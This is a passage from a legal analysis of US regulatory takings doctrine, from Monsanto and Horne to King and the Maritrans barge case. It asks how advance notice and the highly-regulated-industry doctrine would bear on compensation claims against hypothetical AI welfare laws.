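A law that only postpones duties until a trigger occurs is less risky for the government, because it does not guarantee that no other rules will be imposed. Legislators can also limit a promise by writing exceptions into it. In the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), drug companies claimed that an Oregon disclosure law took their trade secrets. Judge Bea agreed that the claim failed, reasoning that Oregon's trade secret laws had long contained a public interest exception, which made it less reasonable to expect absolute protection.

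### After 1978: terms announced in advance

From October 1978, Monsanto knew how the EPA could use any data it submitted. Monsanto would have ten years of exclusive use of data on new active ingredients. Rivals could then rely on the data, but they had to offer to pay for it until 15 years after its submission, after which they could use it for free. The EPA could release most safety data at any time. Blackmun concluded that a company that submitted data on these terms could hardly complain when the agency followed them.

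Under these terms, the EPA could publish certain details, including manufacturing processes, only if its administrator determined that disclosure was necessary to protect health or the environment from an unreasonable risk. Monsanto could not know in 1979 whether an administrator would ever make such a finding about its product. The Court still held that disclosing data submitted after September 1978, as the law then allowed, would not be a taking.

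This is probably the most useful part of *Monsanto* for a legislature considering a conditional AI welfare rule, which would also depend on an official finding. It suggests that notice can count even when the owner does not know whether the restriction will ever apply. But the justices did not discuss the provision separately, and the pesticide administrator was applying a familiar kind of risk standard. A finding that an AI system can suffer would be much harder to predict, and a company would argue that notice of such a remote possibility should count for less.

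The majority measured Monsanto's expectations from the day the company submitted its data, even though much of the spending would have come earlier. The trial judge found that developing a pesticide can take 14 to 22 years, so Monsanto would have spent much of the money behind a 1979 application before Congress changed the terms. The majority did not explain why it used the submission date, but until then Monsanto could still have kept its secrets by not applying.

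For AI, the equivalent of a submission might be an application for permission to deploy a finished model. If so, a welfare law passed after training but before the application would give the company timely notice, even if it had already spent $2 billion. The company would object that the test protects *investment-backed* expectations, and that a warning is of little use after the money has been spent. *Monsanto* supports the government to some extent, but only if the company has a real choice about whether to apply.

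### How voluntary the exchange was

Notice defeated Monsanto's post-1978 claims partly because the company received something in return. Blackmun wrote that when a company knows the terms, and they are rationally related to a legitimate government interest, voluntarily giving up data for the economic advantages of registration is not a taking. This *voluntary exchange* argument explains why notice could defeat Monsanto's claims, while the *Palazzolo* majority later refused to let notice alone defeat the claims of a landowner who had not agreed to anything when his company's land passed to him.

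Monsanto answered that making it surrender property to get a benefit was an unconstitutional condition. Under that doctrine, the government may not demand that people give up a constitutional right in return for something it could lawfully refuse them. Blackmun noted that Monsanto had not disputed the government's power to regulate pesticide sales. He quoted Brandeis's dissent in *Mahon* on the burdens that come with doing business in a civilized community. He also pointed out that Monsanto had kept expanding its research and submitting data after 1978, and that it could sell a product only abroad if it valued secrecy more than the American market.

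The fact that Monsanto kept applying is weaker evidence than Blackmun suggested. A company that has spent 15 years on a product may accept terms it considers unfair because abandoning the product would cost more. Monsanto's decision shows that it valued registration more than the secrets, but it would have made the same decision whether the government's demand was legitimate or extortionate. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether the government was offering a real benefit or making owners give up their secrets to do something they were already entitled to do.

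### The limits set in Nollan and Horne

In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the beach-access case that Kennedy later relied on in *Palazzolo*, the justices disagreed about how far this reasoning went. Brennan, who had joined the *Monsanto* majority, argued in dissent that the Nollans were in the same position as Monsanto after 1978. He said they knew that a permit for a larger house would require them to let the public walk along their beach, and that the state had imposed this condition on all 43 earlier proposals for new shorefront development in their tract.

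Scalia replied for the majority in a footnote that building on one's own land, even with a permit requirement, "cannot remotely be described" as a government benefit. Announcing that a permit would require the owner to give up a property interest therefore did not create a voluntary exchange. Otherwise, the government could require a permit for any ordinary activity, announce a condition and treat everyone who applied as having agreed to it.

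The Court applied the same limit to businesses in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A federal program required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government without payment, 47 percent in one year and 30 percent in the next. When the Horne family refused, the government fined them about $480,000 for the missing raisins and added a penalty of just over $200,000. The government argued that growers had chosen to enter the raisin market and could plant other crops or sell their grapes for wine.

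Eight justices joined the part of Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion that rejected this argument. Roberts wrote that *Monsanto* does not extend to "basic and familiar uses of property", and that selling produce is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property. The case summary *Takings Clause* quotes his contrast between dangerous pesticides and raisins, which he called "a healthy snack". The Hornes could hardly claim surprise, because the set-aside program operated under a 1937 statute, but this advance notice did not help the government.

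The owner also has to get something from the exchange. The Copyright Office demanded that a small publisher hand over copies of its books or pay fines. The publisher already had copyright whether or not it complied, so the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., found no benefit that could justify the demand, as Stanford Fair Use's *Valancourt Books, LLC v. Merrick Garland* explains. A welfare statute that only imposed duties on every owner of an AI system would also give owners nothing in return, which would weaken any attempt by the government to defend it as an exchange.

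Kelman (2019), in *Is Nollan Just an Exactions Case?*, thinks later courts have neglected an argument for the government that is also in *Nollan*. Scalia accepted that if the state can lawfully refuse a permit, it may instead grant the permit with a condition that serves the same purpose as the refusal. For example, if a new house would block the public's view of the ocean, the state could require the owner to provide a viewing spot on the property. California lost because its condition was a path along the beach, which did nothing for people on the road whose view the house would block. Kelman argues that compensation rules should not push the government toward a ban when both it and the owner would prefer a conditional permit.

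### Whether AI is more like pesticides or raisins

Musser suggests that a license to operate an AI model might be a benefit of the kind Monsanto received. Musser reports that some scholars think the government can avoid takings claims over information that license applicants submit just by not promising secrecy, while others think that making a company forfeit its property to get a license is an unconstitutional condition. The AI company xAI has already invoked *Monsanto* against a California disclosure law.

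A company's best argument is that running its own model on its own chips is an ordinary use of property. A new license requirement would not change that, because the Nollans needed a permit too. The company could add that the Court treated pesticides differently from raisins because pesticides are dangerous. An AI welfare rule would protect the system from its owner, and the system might pose no danger to the public.

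The government's best argument is that Roberts was defending familiar activities, and operating a machine that may be able to suffer is not one of them. If the evidence were strong enough, a legislature could ban such a system, much as states forbid owners to torment their animals. A license with welfare conditions would leave the company better off than a ban. But this argument assumes that the government could impose the ban without paying, which the company would also dispute.

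The government would also have to match the conditions to the reason for the license. Suppose Congress licenses powerful models only to prevent cyberattacks, then requires licensees to give the government a copy of every retired model's weights to preserve them for the model's sake. That condition has little to do with cyberattacks, and under *Nollan* it would probably fail for the same reason as the beach path. The condition would be more likely to survive if Congress had created the license partly to prevent harm to AI systems and could lawfully refuse one on that ground.

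Pesticide registration seems the closer comparison for a new type of system that needs a license before anyone can deploy it. The raisin comparison fits better when a legislature imposes a license on companies that already run their models without one. For most welfare rules, the government could lose the voluntary exchange argument and still win the case. *Horne* involved a physical transfer of property, and Roberts distinguished that from a limit on production or sales, even one that cost growers just as much. Courts would still apply the Penn Central test to a ban on certain training methods or uses, with notice as one factor. The choice of comparison matters most if the government demands a copy of the weights or a share of a company's computing capacity, because early notice would then help the government little unless the company had received a real benefit in return.

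## Pension funds and other highly regulated industries: from Connolly to King v. United States

Monsanto lost its claim over the data it submitted before October 1972 partly because the government had long regulated pesticides. Courts have built a wider doctrine on the same idea. They expect companies in a *highly regulated industry*, one that has been heavily regulated for a long time, to anticipate further rules. Such a company has trouble showing that it reasonably expected not to face a new rule, and it can lose on this point even if nobody announced that rule in advance. A legislature might therefore hope that a few early AI welfare laws would count as notice of stricter ones later.

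### Employers who left their pension plans

The leading Supreme Court decisions concern multiemployer pension plans, funds that many companies, usually in one trade, pay into for their workers. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) regulated these plans and created a federal insurer to pay limited benefits when a plan failed. If a plan failed within five years of an employer's departure, the employer could owe part of the shortfall, up to 30 percent of its net worth. In 1980 Congress made departing employers pay their share of a plan's shortfall whether or not the plan failed.

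In *Connolly v. Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation* (1986), opponents of the law brought a facial challenge in the U.S. Supreme Court, claiming that the law was invalid by its terms. They argued that it overrode contracts limiting employers to fixed contributions. The Court answered, much as Brandeis had in *Mahon*, that private contracts cannot block regulation. It then applied the Penn Central test and reasoned that, because Congress had been concerned with pensions since long before 1974, employers had "more than sufficient notice" that leaving a plan might bring new obligations.

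The Court also repeated a 1958 decision's statement that people who do business in a regulated field "cannot object if the legislative scheme is buttressed by subsequent amendments" that serve its purpose. That line has become the usual statement of the doctrine. In the 1958 case, Congress barred apartment owners from renting to short-term guests after they had taken out federally insured mortgages.

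In *Concrete Pipe & Products of California, Inc. v. Construction Laborers Pension Trust* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court heard another employer's challenge, this time based on the employer's own figures. Its bill was nearly $300,000, about 46 percent of its shareholders' equity. As in *Penn Central*, the Court held that the loss alone did not establish a taking. The company said it had relied on the old cap of 30 percent of net worth, but the Court saw no reasonable basis for expecting Congress never to lift the cap.

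The cap was one term of a general law, unlike the guarantee in *Monsanto*, which covered particular data. By the same reasoning, a first AI welfare law with light duties would not entitle developers to assume the duties would stay light.

### Three questions from a uranium cleanup

In *Commonwealth Edison Company v. United States* (2001), the Federal Circuit turned these ideas into a list of questions. From 1969, Commonwealth Edison, an Illinois utility, sent uranium to government plants to be enriched into reactor fuel. The government had already contaminated the plants while making material for weapons. In 1992, Congress charged the utilities up to $150 million a year toward the cleanup, and Edison had paid about $95.5 million by the time of its complaint.

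Edison lost by eight votes to three. The majority held that a bare duty to pay money is not a taking, because it does not fall on any particular property. It considered the charge instead under the Due Process Clause, which forbids arbitrary legislation. To decide what Edison could reasonably have expected, Judge Timothy Dyk asked three questions:

1. Did the company operate in a highly regulated industry?
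2. Did it know of the problem when it engaged in the activity?
3. Given the regulatory environment at the time, could it reasonably have anticipated the measure?

He answered yes to all three. Few activities face more regulation than nuclear power. Edison's lawyer conceded that the industry had known since the 1950s that the plants would need decontamination. And a 1980 pollution law known as Superfund had made companies liable for past contamination even if they had only arranged for someone else to process their hazardous material. For the years before 1980, the majority relied on older pollution statutes and the law of nuisance.

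The third question sets a low bar. It was enough that an "extension of existing law could be foreseen as reasonably possible," even if existing law did not come close to imposing the charge. The majority left open whether a yes to just one of the questions would defeat a company's expectations.

Judge Daniel Friedman thought the result unfair. In *Maine Yankee Atomic Power Company v. United States* (2001), which the Federal Circuit decided the same day, he followed the majority in Edison's case only because its ruling bound him. He wrote that the utilities had bought fuel at fixed prices and had no reason to suspect that the government would bill them again years later. Maine Yankee had stopped buying six years before the 1992 law, which charged it $25 million. The three dissenters in Edison's case adopted Friedman's reasoning. He had the better argument about the 1970s, since no law then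 suggested that a customer might have to pay to clean up the government's own plant. Superfund makes the majority's position more convincing for purchases after 1980.

### From uranium to coal leases

The same year, a coal company called Rith Energy argued that *Palazzolo* had ended this line of reasoning. Rith had bought coal leases in Tennessee eight years after Congress passed the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977. Federal officials revoked its permit because the mine was likely to pollute an aquifer. By then, Rith had extracted about 9 percent of the coal it hoped to mine. It lost its takings case two months before the Supreme Court decided *Palazzolo* and asked the appeals court to reconsider.

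The Federal Circuit ruled against the coal company in *Rith Energy, Inc. v. United States* (2001). The judges read *Palazzolo* as rejecting the idea that a government may take any property without paying if it announces its intention far enough ahead. But they did not think the Supreme Court had made expectations irrelevant, and they called them "especially important" for a business in a highly regulated industry. Rith's leases warned that it might not get permits, and the low price it paid probably reflected that risk. The company had also made a substantial profit on the coal it did mine, so its claim would have been weak even if the court had ignored expectations.

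In *Appolo Fuels, Inc. v. United States* (2004), following two decisions from 2003, the Federal Circuit held that the three questions apply equally in takings law. The case is the closest precedent so far for a conditional AI welfare rule. Under the 1977 mining act, anyone whose interests might be harmed by mining can petition the government to declare land unsuitable for it. After a hearing, officials may grant the petition on several grounds, including damage to a water supply. Appolo began leasing land near Fern Lake, on the border of Tennessee and Kentucky, in 1989. In 1994 it applied for a permit, and the city of Middlesboro, which drew its water from the lake, joined a conservation group in filing a petition. Two years later officials closed 3,780 acres to surface mining.

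Appolo said its long experience in the industry had led it to expect that nobody would file a petition and that officials would not grant one. Dyk, writing for the court, held that the statute gave enough notice by setting out the procedure and the grounds. He saw no need for a trial on what Appolo had expected. The court assumed that Appolo had lost 78 percent of the value of one lease and 92 percent of another, and still found no taking.

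An AI developer that estimated a 10 percent chance of a welfare restriction would probably make Appolo's argument. The decision suggests that the argument fails when a statute specifies the condition, the procedure and the consequence before the company invests. But the government had an easier case against Appolo than it would have against an AI developer, because everyone knew that surface mining could pollute water, and the court relied on the danger to public health as well as on Appolo's expectations.

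### The Teamsters' pensions

In *King v. United States* (2025), the Federal Circuit applied the doctrine to people who had not gone into business. ERISA's anti-cutback rule generally forbids pension plans to reduce benefits that workers have already earned. Under a 1980 exception, a multiemployer plan could cut benefits once it could no longer pay those due that year. By 2014, many plans could still pay their current retirees but were heading for failure, and paying full benefits was using up money that younger members would need.

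The Multiemployer Pension Reform Act of 2014 let a multiemployer pension plan cut benefits early if it expected to run out of money within about 15 years. The Treasury had to approve the cuts, which could be no larger than necessary to keep the plan solvent. The law exempted people over 80 or disabled. Members could vote against a proposal, but the law counted each uncast vote as a vote in favor.

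In 2017, a New York Teamsters' pension fund that expected to become insolvent in 2026 applied to cut retirees' pensions by 29 percent and active workers' benefits by 18 percent. No majority voted to stop the cuts. Retirees sued the federal government in 2018. Congress changed course in 2021 and offered money to struggling plans. The fund received more than $963 million, and by March 2023 it had repaid eligible members what they had lost, without interest. The suit continued because repayment can reduce the compensation owed for a taking but does not undo the taking.

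The retirees first argued that Congress had committed a per se taking by letting the fund appropriate their money for other members. Dyk, who again wrote the opinion, rejected this because the retirees had a contractual right to be paid but owned none of the fund's assets. The court then applied the Penn Central test and ruled against them on all three factors.

On economic impact, a 29 percent cut lasting about five years was not severe enough to support a takings claim. The true loss was probably smaller, since the fund would have failed in 2026 without the law. Calculations by the retirees' own expert put the loss nearer 10 percent of the present value of their pensions. Comparing the loss with what would have happened without the law could also shrink an AI company's claim. If a welfare rule bans a model that its owner would have replaced within a year anyway, the owner loses roughly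 a year of revenue from it.

The trial judge, Richard Hertling of the Court of Federal Claims, had thought that the three questions about expectations favored the retirees, although he concluded that the law had not interfered too much with what they could expect. The Federal Circuit thought the questions favored the government. Congress had created the anti-cutback rule, had always allowed some exceptions to it, and had amended pension law in 1980, 1994 and 2006. Those amendments differed in detail but shared a "common purpose" with the 2014 law, which was to strengthen multiemployer plans and prevent insolvency. When the retirees argued that the cuts were unprecedented, the court replied that the law would survive even if that were true.

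The character of the law also counted against the retirees, because Congress was trying to keep many large plans from collapsing, it had limited the cuts to what each plan needed, and current retirees would also benefit if their plan survived.

The reasoning about expectations is the weakest part of the decision. Dyk first asks whether the claimant operated in a highly regulated industry, but a retired Teamster does not operate a pension business. An employer can study pension law before it joins a plan, while most workers get the plan that comes with the job. The court also never settles Dyk's second question, which is when the retirees knew, or should have known, that their fund was in trouble. An AI developer with a legal department would have a weaker argument on both points.

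The Supreme Court docket for *King v. United States* (2026) shows that the retirees asked the justices in January 2026 to review the case. Epstein, the early critic of the notice argument, joined one of the briefs. Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Won't Review Federal Circuit Takings Ruling In Pension Case* (2026) reports that the Court declined the case on June 1.

### Owners who had a way out

Owners in regulated fields sometimes win takings claims. In *Cienega Gardens v. United States* (2003), the Federal Circuit found a taking in a federal program for low-income housing. The government insured cheap mortgages that covered 90 percent of a project's cost, and developers accepted limits on rents and tenants for as long as the insurance lasted. The mortgages ran for 40 years, but a developer could pay one off after 20 and then charge market rents. As those dates approached, Congress feared that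 too many owners would leave the program, so it passed laws in 1988 and 1990 that blocked most of them from leaving. It did not restore the right to leave until 1996.

The government argued that owners in such a heavily regulated program should have expected the rules to change. The court disagreed because the owners had accepted 20 years of regulation in return for a stated right to leave, and had invested on that basis. It also thought Congress had made a few owners pay for housing that taxpayers should have funded. The owners in the test cases had lost about 96 percent of their return on equity.

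This is hard to reconcile with *Concrete Pipe*, where an employer had also relied on an existing rule. The best distinction is that the owners' mortgage papers, which were on government forms, included the right to leave as an inducement to join. An AI welfare law that offered developers a fixed period of regulation followed by freedom from it would create the same kind of expectation.

Later decisions made such claims much harder to win. In *CCA Associates v. United States* (2011), the Federal Circuit ruled against the owner of an apartment complex near New Orleans that was in the same program. The laws had kept the owner from paying off its mortgage for five years and ten days. The trial judge first found a loss of 81.25 percent by comparing the owner's return on equity during those years with what it would otherwise have earned. But a 2007 ruling in the Cienega Gardens litigation had required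 courts to measure such losses against the value of the whole property, which put the loss at 18 percent.

The percentage loss depends heavily on how it is measured. Suppose a five-year restriction cuts a $4 million building's annual income from $200,000 to $40,000. The owner loses 80 percent of the income for those years, but the total loss of $800,000 is 20 percent of the building's value.

The owner also had to show that industry practice made it reasonable to treat the right to leave as the main reason for investing. Its partners had sold the early tax benefits and kept much of the long-term gain, but the court did not think this was enough. The judges made clear that they used the 2007 method because precedent bound them, whatever they thought of the criticisms.

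The method may favor AI companies over landlords. A building outlasts a five-year restriction by decades, while a model may earn most of its revenue within three years of release. If a model would earn $300 million a year for three years, a suspension covering the last two would cost its owner two thirds of the total.

### How large a loss must be

In *King*, the court supported its view of the 29 percent cut by citing larger losses that earlier courts had refused to compensate. Two of those losses came from *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), about a ban on brickmaking in part of Los Angeles, and *Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926), about zoning.

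| Case | Claimed loss | What the figure measures | Taking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hadacheck* (1915) | 92.5% | Value of the land | No |
| *Euclid* (1926) | 75% | Value of the land | No |
| *Concrete Pipe* (1993) | 46% | Shareholders' equity | No |
| *Rith Energy* (2001) | 91% | Coal the company hoped to mine | No |
| *Cienega Gardens* (2003) | 96% | Return on equity while the restriction lasted | Yes |
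| *Appolo Fuels* (2004) | 78% and 92% | Value of two leases, as the court assumed | No |
| *CCA Associates* (2011) | 18% | Value of the whole property | No |
| *King* (2025) | 29% | Pension payments over about five years | No |

Courts disagree on the first figure, which is 87.5 percent in *Penn Central* and *King* and 92.5 percent in *Rith Energy*. The higher figure is correct, because the land was worth about $800,000 for brickmaking and $60,000 without it.

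The percentages are of limited use because they measure different things. In several of these cases the courts also relied on the owner's expectations or on a danger to the public, so the decisions do not mean that a 90 percent loss is never enough. The low end of the range is more informative, because the Federal Circuit said in *CCA Associates* that it knew of no case in which a court had found a taking when the loss was below 50 percent. A company suing over a federal AI welfare rule would therefore probably fail if it had lost less than half the value of its property, even if it had received no early notice. Notice is likely to change the result only for rules that cause larger losses.

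### Rent regulation in New York

The doctrine also reaches ordinary landlords who never joined a federal program. In *74 Pinehurst LLC v. New York* (2023), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, rejected a challenge to New York's rent stabilization law. The state had tightened the law in 2019, partly by repealing provisions that let owners remove apartments from the system once rents or tenants' incomes rose high enough. The court reasoned that landlords should have anticipated that the rules could change again, because New York City had regulated rents this way since 1969 and the rules had changed many times. Like the owners in *Cienega Gardens*, the landlords had lost a way to leave the regulated system, but general legislation had given them that option, while the *Cienega Gardens* owners had it under documents they signed to enter a program.

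The Supreme Court declined to hear the landlords' appeal in February 2024. Justice Thomas agreed because their claims were too general, but wrote that the underlying question was important and that the Court should take it up in an appropriate case. He focused mainly on whether the law amounts to a physical occupation, because it limits a landlord's power to remove tenants when their leases end. If the Court accepted that argument, the law would be a per se taking, and half a century of rent regulation would not help the government defend it.

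### Whether each rule licenses the next

Takings law has no fixed list of highly regulated industries. Courts have counted pensions, nuclear power and coal mining among them without setting a minimum number of rules or years. Some writers call these industries "closely regulated," which can cause confusion with a separate Fourth Amendment doctrine about searches. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a yard that dismantled cars, the Supreme Court held that officials may inspect a closely regulated business without a warrant if certain safeguards exist. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court refused to add hotels to the category and said it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards.

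An AI company could not rely on *Patel* to show that it was outside a highly regulated industry for takings purposes, because the search cases concern how much privacy a business can expect from inspectors. In a takings case, the court considers what further rules an owner should have foreseen, and the answer affects only one factor of the *Penn Central* test.

Without a fixed list of highly regulated industries, the doctrine seems to have no stopping point. Each rule makes an industry more regulated, which makes the next rule easier to foresee, until an owner can hardly claim to be surprised. A government could then gradually reduce the compensation it owes by legislating often, even though *Palazzolo* stops it from doing so with a single announcement.

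Defenders of the doctrine can reply that a new rule must resemble the old ones in purpose. The line quoted in *Connolly* covers only amendments that serve the original legislative end, *Commonwealth Edison* concerns an extension of existing law, and the court in *King* relied on a common purpose. This requirement limits the doctrine, but a court can loosen it by describing the purpose more broadly. The anti-cutback rule protected earned pensions, and the 2014 law reduced them. The Federal Circuit could find a common purpose only by looking at the health of the plans instead of the security of each retiree's benefits.

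The same problem would arise with AI. Suppose that by 2032 developers must test their models for dangerous abilities and report security failures, and the legislature then bans a training method because it may cause AI systems to suffer. The ban extends the earlier laws if they were meant to prevent harm from AI development, but it is a new kind of rule if they were meant to protect people, because it protects the system from its owner. The second, narrower reading is more convincing. Even if a court agreed that AI was a highly regulated industry, nothing in a security law would lead a developer to expect limits on how it treats a model for the model's own sake.

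A legislature could avoid this dispute by passing a law about AI welfare itself, perhaps one that at first only required companies to record how they train models and what they do with retired ones. A later restriction would then serve the same purpose as an existing law. *Appolo Fuels* suggests that the law would give stronger notice if it also set out a procedure for imposing the restriction. But a single recent statute would not make AI a highly regulated industry. ERISA was 40 years old when Congress allowed the pension cuts, and the mining act had been in force for 12 years when Appolo signed its first lease.

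Developers could also argue more convincingly than the claimants in the earlier cases that they did not know of the problem. Nobody in those cases disputed that uranium is hazardous or that mining can pollute a lake. A developer could say it knew only that some people thought AI systems might be able to suffer. A conditional rule would show the developer that the legislature took the possibility seriously, but its trigger would also be evidence that the legislature did not yet know whether the problem existed.

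## Florida wetlands and single-hull barges: rules discussed before they were enacted

Developers could read a conditional AI welfare statute, but officials and campaigners often discuss a restriction for years before a legislature enacts it. When an owner later sues, the government may argue that this discussion was enough notice. The Federal Circuit accepted a version of that argument against a Florida landowner in 1999. The same year, a judge of the Court of Federal Claims rejected it in a case about oil barges, even though a federal agency had formally proposed the rule seven years before the company bought the barges.

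### Forty acres in the Florida Keys

In 1973 Lloyd Good and his mother bought 40 acres of undeveloped land on Lower Sugarloaf Key, 32 of them marsh. In the sales contract, they acknowledged "certain problems" in getting state and federal permission to dredge and fill. For the next seven years, Good did not apply for a permit. When he hired a planning firm in 1980, their agreement described obtaining the permits as "at best difficult and by no means assured."

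The Army Corps of Engineers must approve the filling of wetlands next to navigable water. Smith (1999), in *Lloyd A. Good, Jr. v. United States*, recounts that the Corps approved Good's plan for 54 house lots and a marina in 1983, a modified plan in 1984, and much the same project in 1988. State and local officials were less willing, and Good never got the last approval he needed, from a regional water authority. In 1990 he asked the Corps to approve a smaller project of 16 homes, which would still have destroyed about ten acres of wetland. By then the federal government had listed the Lower Keys marsh rabbit as endangered, and it added the silver rice rat in 1991. Federal wildlife officials concluded that either project would threaten the survival of both animals, and the Corps refused the permit in 1994.

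Good sued for $2.5 million. In *Good v. United States* (1997), Judge Merow ruled against him without a trial, and Good appealed. His lawyers included John Roberts, who later became chief justice and wrote the raisin decision, *Horne*.

Good argued that he could not have expected a refusal on grounds that were not in any law when he bought the land. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act in December 1973, after his purchase, and the Corps had repeatedly given him permission under the laws that already existed when he bought. Judge Smith called Good's position "not entirely unreasonable" but rejected it, and the court decided the case on expectations alone.

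Smith relied on the "regulatory climate" of 1973. The Corps had announced in 1968 that it would consider wildlife, pollution and ecology when it reviewed permits, and by 1973 it had refused some on environmental grounds alone. The contract showed that Good knew permission might be hard to get. While Good waited, Smith noted, Congress passed the Endangered Species Act, the Corps twice widened its authority over wetlands, and Florida passed its own endangered species law and a law tightening state control over development in the Keys. "Surely Appellant was not oblivious to this trend," Smith wrote. He said the delay did not bar Good's claim but made it harder for him to say he was surprised.

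The events before the purchase are much better evidence than those after it. Laws passed between late 1973 and 1979 cannot show what a buyer should have expected earlier in 1973. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court did not apply a later promise of secrecy to data the company had already submitted, and a warning that comes after the investment should be treated the same way. The later laws are relevant to what Good spent on planners and applications from 1980, but he was suing mainly over the value of the land. Smith could have reached the same result from the earlier events alone, but the case would then have been about a permit system that already existed and was becoming stricter.

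Nearly everything Smith cited as part of the climate was an official act, such as a statute, a regulation or a refused permit. He mentioned rising environmental awareness only as something officials had already turned into rules. A government that could point only to articles, conferences and failed bills about AI welfare would have much weaker evidence. Its position would improve if legislatures had begun to pass related laws, or if the developer had told its investors that welfare rules might restrict its models, much as Good had signed a contract that mentioned the permit problem.

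The Department of Justice said *Good* would make courts look hard at whether a developer's plans were reasonable in light of environmental standards. The ruling's authority is less secure than that suggests, because the Federal Circuit issued it two years before *Palazzolo*. The opinion lets expectations alone decide a claim, even when the owner has lost all use of the land. Other Federal Circuit panels have disagreed about total losses, though the court was still relying on *Good* in 2018. Brian Hodges, a lawyer at the Pacific Legal Foundation, a property-rights group, attacked the approach more broadly in *Brief Amicus Curiae of Pacific Legal Foundation in Support of Petitioners* (2019). He argued that letting one factor settle a case brings back the notice rule that *Palazzolo* rejected, and he pointed out that Texas courts require judges to weigh all three *Penn Central* factors.

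### Betting on looser rules at Love Field

The owners in the 2018 case had predicted that the law would become less strict. In 1980 Congress passed the Wright Amendment, which limited flights from Love Field, an airport in Dallas, to help a newer airport nearby. Most airliners could fly from Love Field only within Texas and to four neighboring states, while planes with 56 seats or fewer could go anywhere. In 1999 a group of investors took over a lease at Love Field and spent $17 million on a six-gate terminal, mainly for an airline that planned to fly larger planes refitted with 56 first-class seats.

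That airline went bankrupt after eight months. The terminal's only other airline left in 2001, and nobody used the gates again. The investors nevertheless paid $6.5 million in 2003 for the lease on the surrounding site. In 2006 Congress scheduled the flight limits to end after eight years, but it told Dallas to reduce the airport from 32 gates to 20. The city demolished the investors' terminal in 2009.

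The trial judge, Margaret Sweeney, found that the investors had reasonably expected Congress to repeal the limits. She awarded them $133.5 million, based on what the property would have been worth without them. The Federal Circuit reversed her decision in *Love Terminal Partners, L.P. v. United States* (2018), in an opinion by Dyk, who had also written *Commonwealth Edison*. The investors had lost about $13 million between 1999 and 2006 and had offered no evidence that the terminal had any value for passenger flights while the limits applied. Dyk added that the expectations factor does not protect "private predictions of regulatory change."

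He also doubted that the prediction had been reasonable. By the time the group first invested, repeal bills had failed in 1989 and 1991. A 1992 Transportation Department study had found that repeal would benefit consumers, but the study was seven years old by then. A 1997 law had loosened the limits but fell far short of repealing them. The investors' business plan treated the limits as an advantage because they would keep competitors away.

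In asking the Supreme Court to review the case, the investors argued that a property's market value reflects likely changes in the law, and that compensation should depend on everything an owner could do with the property (Love Terminal Partners, 2019). A gold bar used as a paperweight, they wrote, is still worth the price of gold. Francisco, Grant and colleagues replied for the government, in *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, that this would turn the Takings Clause into an "insurance policy" for speculators, who would keep the profit if their predictions came true but could ask the public to pay if they failed. The government was right that Congress did not owe the investors a repeal. The investors had a stronger complaint about how the repeal happened, because Congress ended the limits in the same law that cut the number of gates.

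### Whether predictions should count both ways

If a stalled bill and an old study cannot support an owner's hope for looser rules, they probably should not support a government's claim that the owner should have expected stricter ones. Dyk wrote that the expectations factor accounts for owners' belief that existing rules will stay in place and that nobody will adopt stricter ones. Taken literally, that makes the law at the time of purchase the baseline whether the proposed rules are looser or stricter, so discussion of AI welfare rules alone would not count against a developer.

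The Federal Circuit has been less even-handed. In *Commonwealth Edison* and *Appolo Fuels*, Judge Dyk held that owners should anticipate stricter rules that are reasonably possible, and he cited *Good* with approval in *Love Terminal*. The 1997 law was some evidence that Congress was loosening the flight limits, much as the laws in *Good* were evidence of tightening. Yet the court counted the tightening trend against Good without counting the loosening trend in favor of the Love Field investors.

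Some asymmetry makes sense. An owner has to show that the government took something, and as Dyk explained, a government that merely leaves an old law in force has not taken anything. A warning about stricter rules is relevant instead to whether the owner had a fair chance to avoid the loss.

The asymmetry is harder to defend when a court assumes that a buyer who had a warning must have paid a discounted price. Suppose a site is worth $10 million under existing rules, $20 million if Congress loosens them and $4 million if Congress tightens them. Buyers think each change has a 25 percent chance. The site should then sell for $11 million, $1 million more than it is worth under existing rules, because the chance of looser rules raises the price more than the risk of stricter ones lowers it. If Congress then tightens the rules, a court that considered only the warning would wrongly conclude that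 the buyer had paid a discounted price.

Dyk did allow predictions one role, in measuring the owner's loss. A court may consider probable changes in the law that had already affected the market price, provided they were unrelated to the action the owner is challenging. Under the *scope-of-the-project* rule, which comes from cases where the government forced owners to sell their land, courts disregard any rise or fall in value caused by the government's own project.

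This rule could reduce the benefit of announcing an AI welfare law early. Suppose a conditional law cuts the market value of an existing model from $1 billion to $400 million, and the trigger a year later cuts it to $200 million. The loss is 50 percent if the court measures from the day before the trigger, and 80 percent if it measures from the day before enactment. The owner would argue that enactment and trigger belong to the same project, so the court should use the 80 percent figure. Otherwise, a legislature could reduce the measured loss by announcing the rule and waiting for prices to fall.

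### A double-hull rule that the Coast Guard dropped

The Maritrans litigation raised the question of what happens when officials propose a stricter rule and then abandon it. In 1980 the US Coast Guard proposed requiring double hulls on all vessels carrying oil, which make a spill less likely if something pierces the outer hull. The National Academy of Sciences studied the idea and found in 1981 that double hulls would prevent 80 percent of spills caused by accidents and more than 25 percent of the oil lost in them. But it concluded that retiring usable single-hull barges would be wasteful and might bankrupt some owners. The Coast Guard withdrew the proposal in 1982.

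Five years later, a new company called Maritrans bought a fleet of tugboats and oil barges for about $240 million. Most of the barges had single hulls. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. In August 1990 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which required new oil vessels to have double hulls. Owners had to refit their existing vessels or retire them by dates that ranged from 1995 to 2015, depending on size and age.

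Maritrans sued in 1996 over 37 barges. The government first argued that shipping was so heavily regulated that Maritrans had no property right the Takings Clause could protect. In 1998, Judge Robert Hodges acknowledged that the United States had regulated shipping since the 1800s but ruled that this did not by itself defeat the claim. He reasoned that regulation affects almost every industry, so letting it defeat any takings claim would leave little of *Mahon*.

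### Theoretically predictable but not reasonably foreseeable

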